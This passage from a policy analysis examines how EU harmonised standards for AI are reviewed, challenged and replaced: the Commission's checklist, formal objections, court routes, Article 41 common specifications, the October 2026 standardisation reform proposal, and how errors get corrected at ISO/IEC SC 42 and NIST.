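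Legislators need engineers with the expertise to design tests, but they can still set limits, as the EU did when it capped the tar in cigarette smoke at 10 milligrams. They also need some control over the test. If the Rotterdam court was right about the ISO method, a cigarette could pass and still deliver more tar to a smoker who blocks part of the filter.

The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge", but said that far more rights experts were taking part than in standards work for other product safety laws. Its main answer to critics is that it reviews each standard before citing it.

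### The Commission's review

Staff of the European Commission's AI Office assess the AI standards, with help from the Joint Research Centre. They use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC and originally intended for outside consultants. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, under this checklist, a standard should be consistent with EU law without interpreting it, and clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". Its tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

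The two AI standards furthest along don't fit this checklist well. prEN 18228 avoids interpreting "acceptable" by leaving the criteria to the provider, but this does not seem to remove arbitrary choices. EN 18286 is almost entirely about the provider's organisation. The Commission cited it anyway, which was sensible because Article 17 regulates that organisation, but it means that the reviewers treat the checklist as guidance rather than strict conditions.

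The review has had some effect, so the Ombudsman had good grounds for finding it meaningful. In February 2025 the Commission's reviewers found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, and its preview of the cybersecurity draft led to extensive rewriting.

However, the Commission can only accept, restrict or reject a standard. If a standard's bias test compared men and women but ignored age, the Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but JTC 21 would have to write the missing part. Refusal also takes time. At the March 2026 hearing, Jan Rempala of the business federation BusinessEurope complained that citation was already slow and that the backlog raised companies' costs (EESC). The reviewers compare the standard with the Act, which sets no figure for acceptable risk, so they can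 reject a standard that ignores age but have little legal basis for preferring a limit of two percentage points to a limit of four.

### Objections and lawsuits

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard does not fully satisfy the law. If the standard has already been cited in the Official Journal, the European Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission presented this procedure to the Ombudsman as a safeguard for fundamental rights. But the Commission decides the outcome, so Parliament can demand an answer but cannot remove the standard. A campaign group cannot file an objection and would have to persuade a government or Parliament to do so.

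Formal objections seem to be rare, given that the European system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards, by BEUC's count. Germany used a similar procedure for construction products, arguing that standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces did not adequately address emissions of dangerous substances. The Commission did not give Germany everything it wanted, so Germany sued and finally lost before the Court of Justice in *Germany v Commission* (C-475/19 P and C-688/19 P, 2020).

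A government can also ask the EU courts to annul the decision that cites a standard, usually within about two months of publication. Individuals face a much harder test, because they must show that the decision concerns them directly and, in many cases, individually. A rejected applicant would almost certainly fail this test, so she would have to sue in a national court and persuade the judge to refer a question to the Court of Justice. The Court can interpret a cited standard, as it did for another construction standard in *Anstar* (C-630/16, 2017), but EU judges usually overturn the Commission's technical assessments only for a manifest error. The applicant's best chance may be to rebut the presumption with evidence about the tool itself. If she won, the company would have to improve its tool, but the faulty standard would remain in force for everyone else.

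These procedures have barely had time to operate on AI, because the citation of EN 18286 took effect only in October 2026.

| Control | Who can start it | Use on AI standards by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before citation | The Commission | One review of all drafts in 2025; one standard cited |
| Formal objection | A member state or Parliament | Apparently none |
| Challenge to a citation in the EU courts | Mainly governments and EU institutions | Apparently none |
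| Common specification | The Commission | None |

### Common specifications

The Commission can write the technical text itself in a common specification, which it cannot do when it reviews a standard. Providers that follow the specification gain the same presumption of conformity as they would from following a cited standard, while those that do not must show that their own solution is at least equivalent.

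Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if two conditions are met. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, delivered something that did not match the request, or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. Second, no standard covering the requirement has been cited in the Official Journal, and no citation is expected within a reasonable period.

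Of the Act's provisions, the ground on fundamental rights most directly addresses the objection about delegation. But if the Commission noticed a fundamental rights problem in a standard only after citing it, it would apparently have to withdraw the citation before it could write a replacement.

For risk management, the standards bodies have already missed the deadline, so the Commission's use of Article 41 now depends on whether waiting until March 2027 for prEN 18228 counts as reasonable. The Commission cannot use Article 41 for general-purpose models yet, because it has never requested a standard for them.

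The Commission drafts a common specification and must consult the AI Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, academics and civil society. CEN, CENELEC and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency have permanent seats on the forum. A committee of member states then votes on the specification, but the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected body, does not. Common specifications therefore move the decision from standards bodies to public officials.

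Business groups mostly want common specifications used only in emergencies. BusinessEurope's *Common specifications* accepts them as a time-limited fallback but warns against a "parallel system". The retail association EuroCommerce (2025) argues that common specifications receive less technical vetting and international scrutiny than standards. CEN and CENELEC add that texts written outside their process can be less transparent and less practical. The point about transparency would be more persuasive if JTC 21 published its experts' affiliations. The national members of CEN and CENELEC also sell standards, so they have a commercial reason to oppose a free alternative.

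*Common Specifications*, a brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), counts ten EU laws that already provide for common specifications and a Commission proposal to add sixteen more. The agency objects that the proposal does not clearly require the Commission to consider harmonised standards first, and that nobody has explained who would take part in the drafting. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards as a basis for regulation, but a common specification that reproduced ISO text could lead to a copyright dispute. According to the brief, the Commission had received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since the March 2024 ruling on public access.

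The Commission's record on medical devices gives some support to doubts about how quickly it can act. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices called for common specifications on products such as coloured contact lenses and wrinkle fillers, but the Commission did not adopt them until December 2022. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plan to write common specifications for AI and might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

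### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs the whole European standards system. EUbusiness summarised the main changes:

- The standards that the Commission requests would have clearer deadlines.
- The law would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure".
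- The Commission could make more use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions and safeguards.
- Companies could rely on interim documents to support conformity while a full standard was still in preparation.
- Other standards organisations could contribute to urgent or highly specialised work.
- European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would face new transparency and accountability requirements.
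- The public would have free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law.

The proposal also aims to coordinate the EU's position in international standards work more closely. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence among the proposal's other elements.

The Commission estimates that the average time to develop a standard would fall from six years to four. That would make little difference to AI standards, since EN 18286 went from request to citation in less than three and a half years and was still late. The interim documents could matter more, because they might give technical specifications the presumption of conformity they now lack. But companies would then gain legal protection from a text that had gone through fewer votes.

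Repositories would remove the need to apply to the Commission for each standard. It is less clear whether the transparency rules would reveal who employs JTC 21's experts, a question the Ombudsman case left unresolved.

CEN and CENELEC support the aim of a faster system but say that several parts of the Commission's proposal could weaken it. In their statement, reproduced in Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), they ask for a system that is stronger and "non frammentato" (not fragmented). The worry about fragmentation is reasonable because, if three organisations could write texts on bias testing, a provider might choose the easiest one unless the Commission made sure that they were equally strict.

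OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and open standards, welcomed the proposal. Adach, writing for the group, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. She argues that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. Her criticism applies well to AI, since developers often publish test methods and tools openly long before a committee could approve them.

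Small-business groups had mixed views of the proposed EU standardisation regulation. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards (SBS) and two allied associations objected that it seemed to limit their role to standards that support EU legislation. Under that rule, SBS could presumably still convene its JTC 21 working group, but it might struggle to pay for experts at SC 42, where many of the underlying texts begin. The groups also feared that free access would use up money for small firms' experts, and they wanted common specifications and outside organisations only as a last resort. They supported citing technical specifications, which could give small firms legal certainty sooner. In the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (3 December 2026), SBS, SMEunited and EBC again called for stronger representation.

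Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and can change any of it. Until they adopt a new law, the 2012 rules continue to apply to the AI standards.

### Correcting an error at SC 42 and at NIST

A tester who wanted SC 42 to correct its unachievable definition of robustness would first have to persuade a national standards body to raise the issue. ISO and IEC review a standard at least every five years, when national bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The committee can also start a revision or an amendment earlier, as it did when it added generative AI to the vocabulary. Either way, the new text goes through drafting and voting again, which can take a year or more. This process makes it hard for one company or government to force through a bad change, but it also delays good changes.

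The same tester could email NIST, whose staff can revise the AI Risk Management Framework without a vote. Under NIST's numbering plan, a small correction would produce version 1.1 and a major revision version 2.0. Yet a small error about the source of two definitions remains uncorrected almost four years after the framework was published. Someone at NIST still has to decide to make even an easy correction, and the agency has had larger changes to consider since the White House ordered a revision in 2025.

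Outsiders have little power to force NIST to act. A US law passed in 2000, usually called the Information Quality Act, lets affected people ask federal agencies to correct information they publish, but courts have generally refused to enforce it. A judge would probably also decline to review a voluntary framework, because it imposes no duties of its own. That reasoning is less convincing in Texas, where a legal defence under state law depends on a NIST profile.

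These differences matter when several documents use the same word. The four documents below all use "risk", but in different senses, and they have different rules for review, correction and replacement.

| Document | Who can change the text | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC, by vote | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation; the Court of Justice can interpret the text |
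| ISO/IEC 42001 | National bodies in ISO and IEC, by vote | None with binding power over the text |
| NIST's framework | NIST | Congress and the White House |
| NIST AI 800-1 | NIST, which has not finished it | Public comments, closed since March 2025 |

Suppose a developer promises customers in Dublin and Dallas that it "manages risk in line with recognised standards", and a dispute follows. An Irish judge can ask the Court of Justice what a clause means if the contract refers to EN 18286, and the answer is binding. If the Texas contract refers to NIST AI 800-1, the judge has to interpret a draft that no institution approved, and the people who wrote it may have left the agency.
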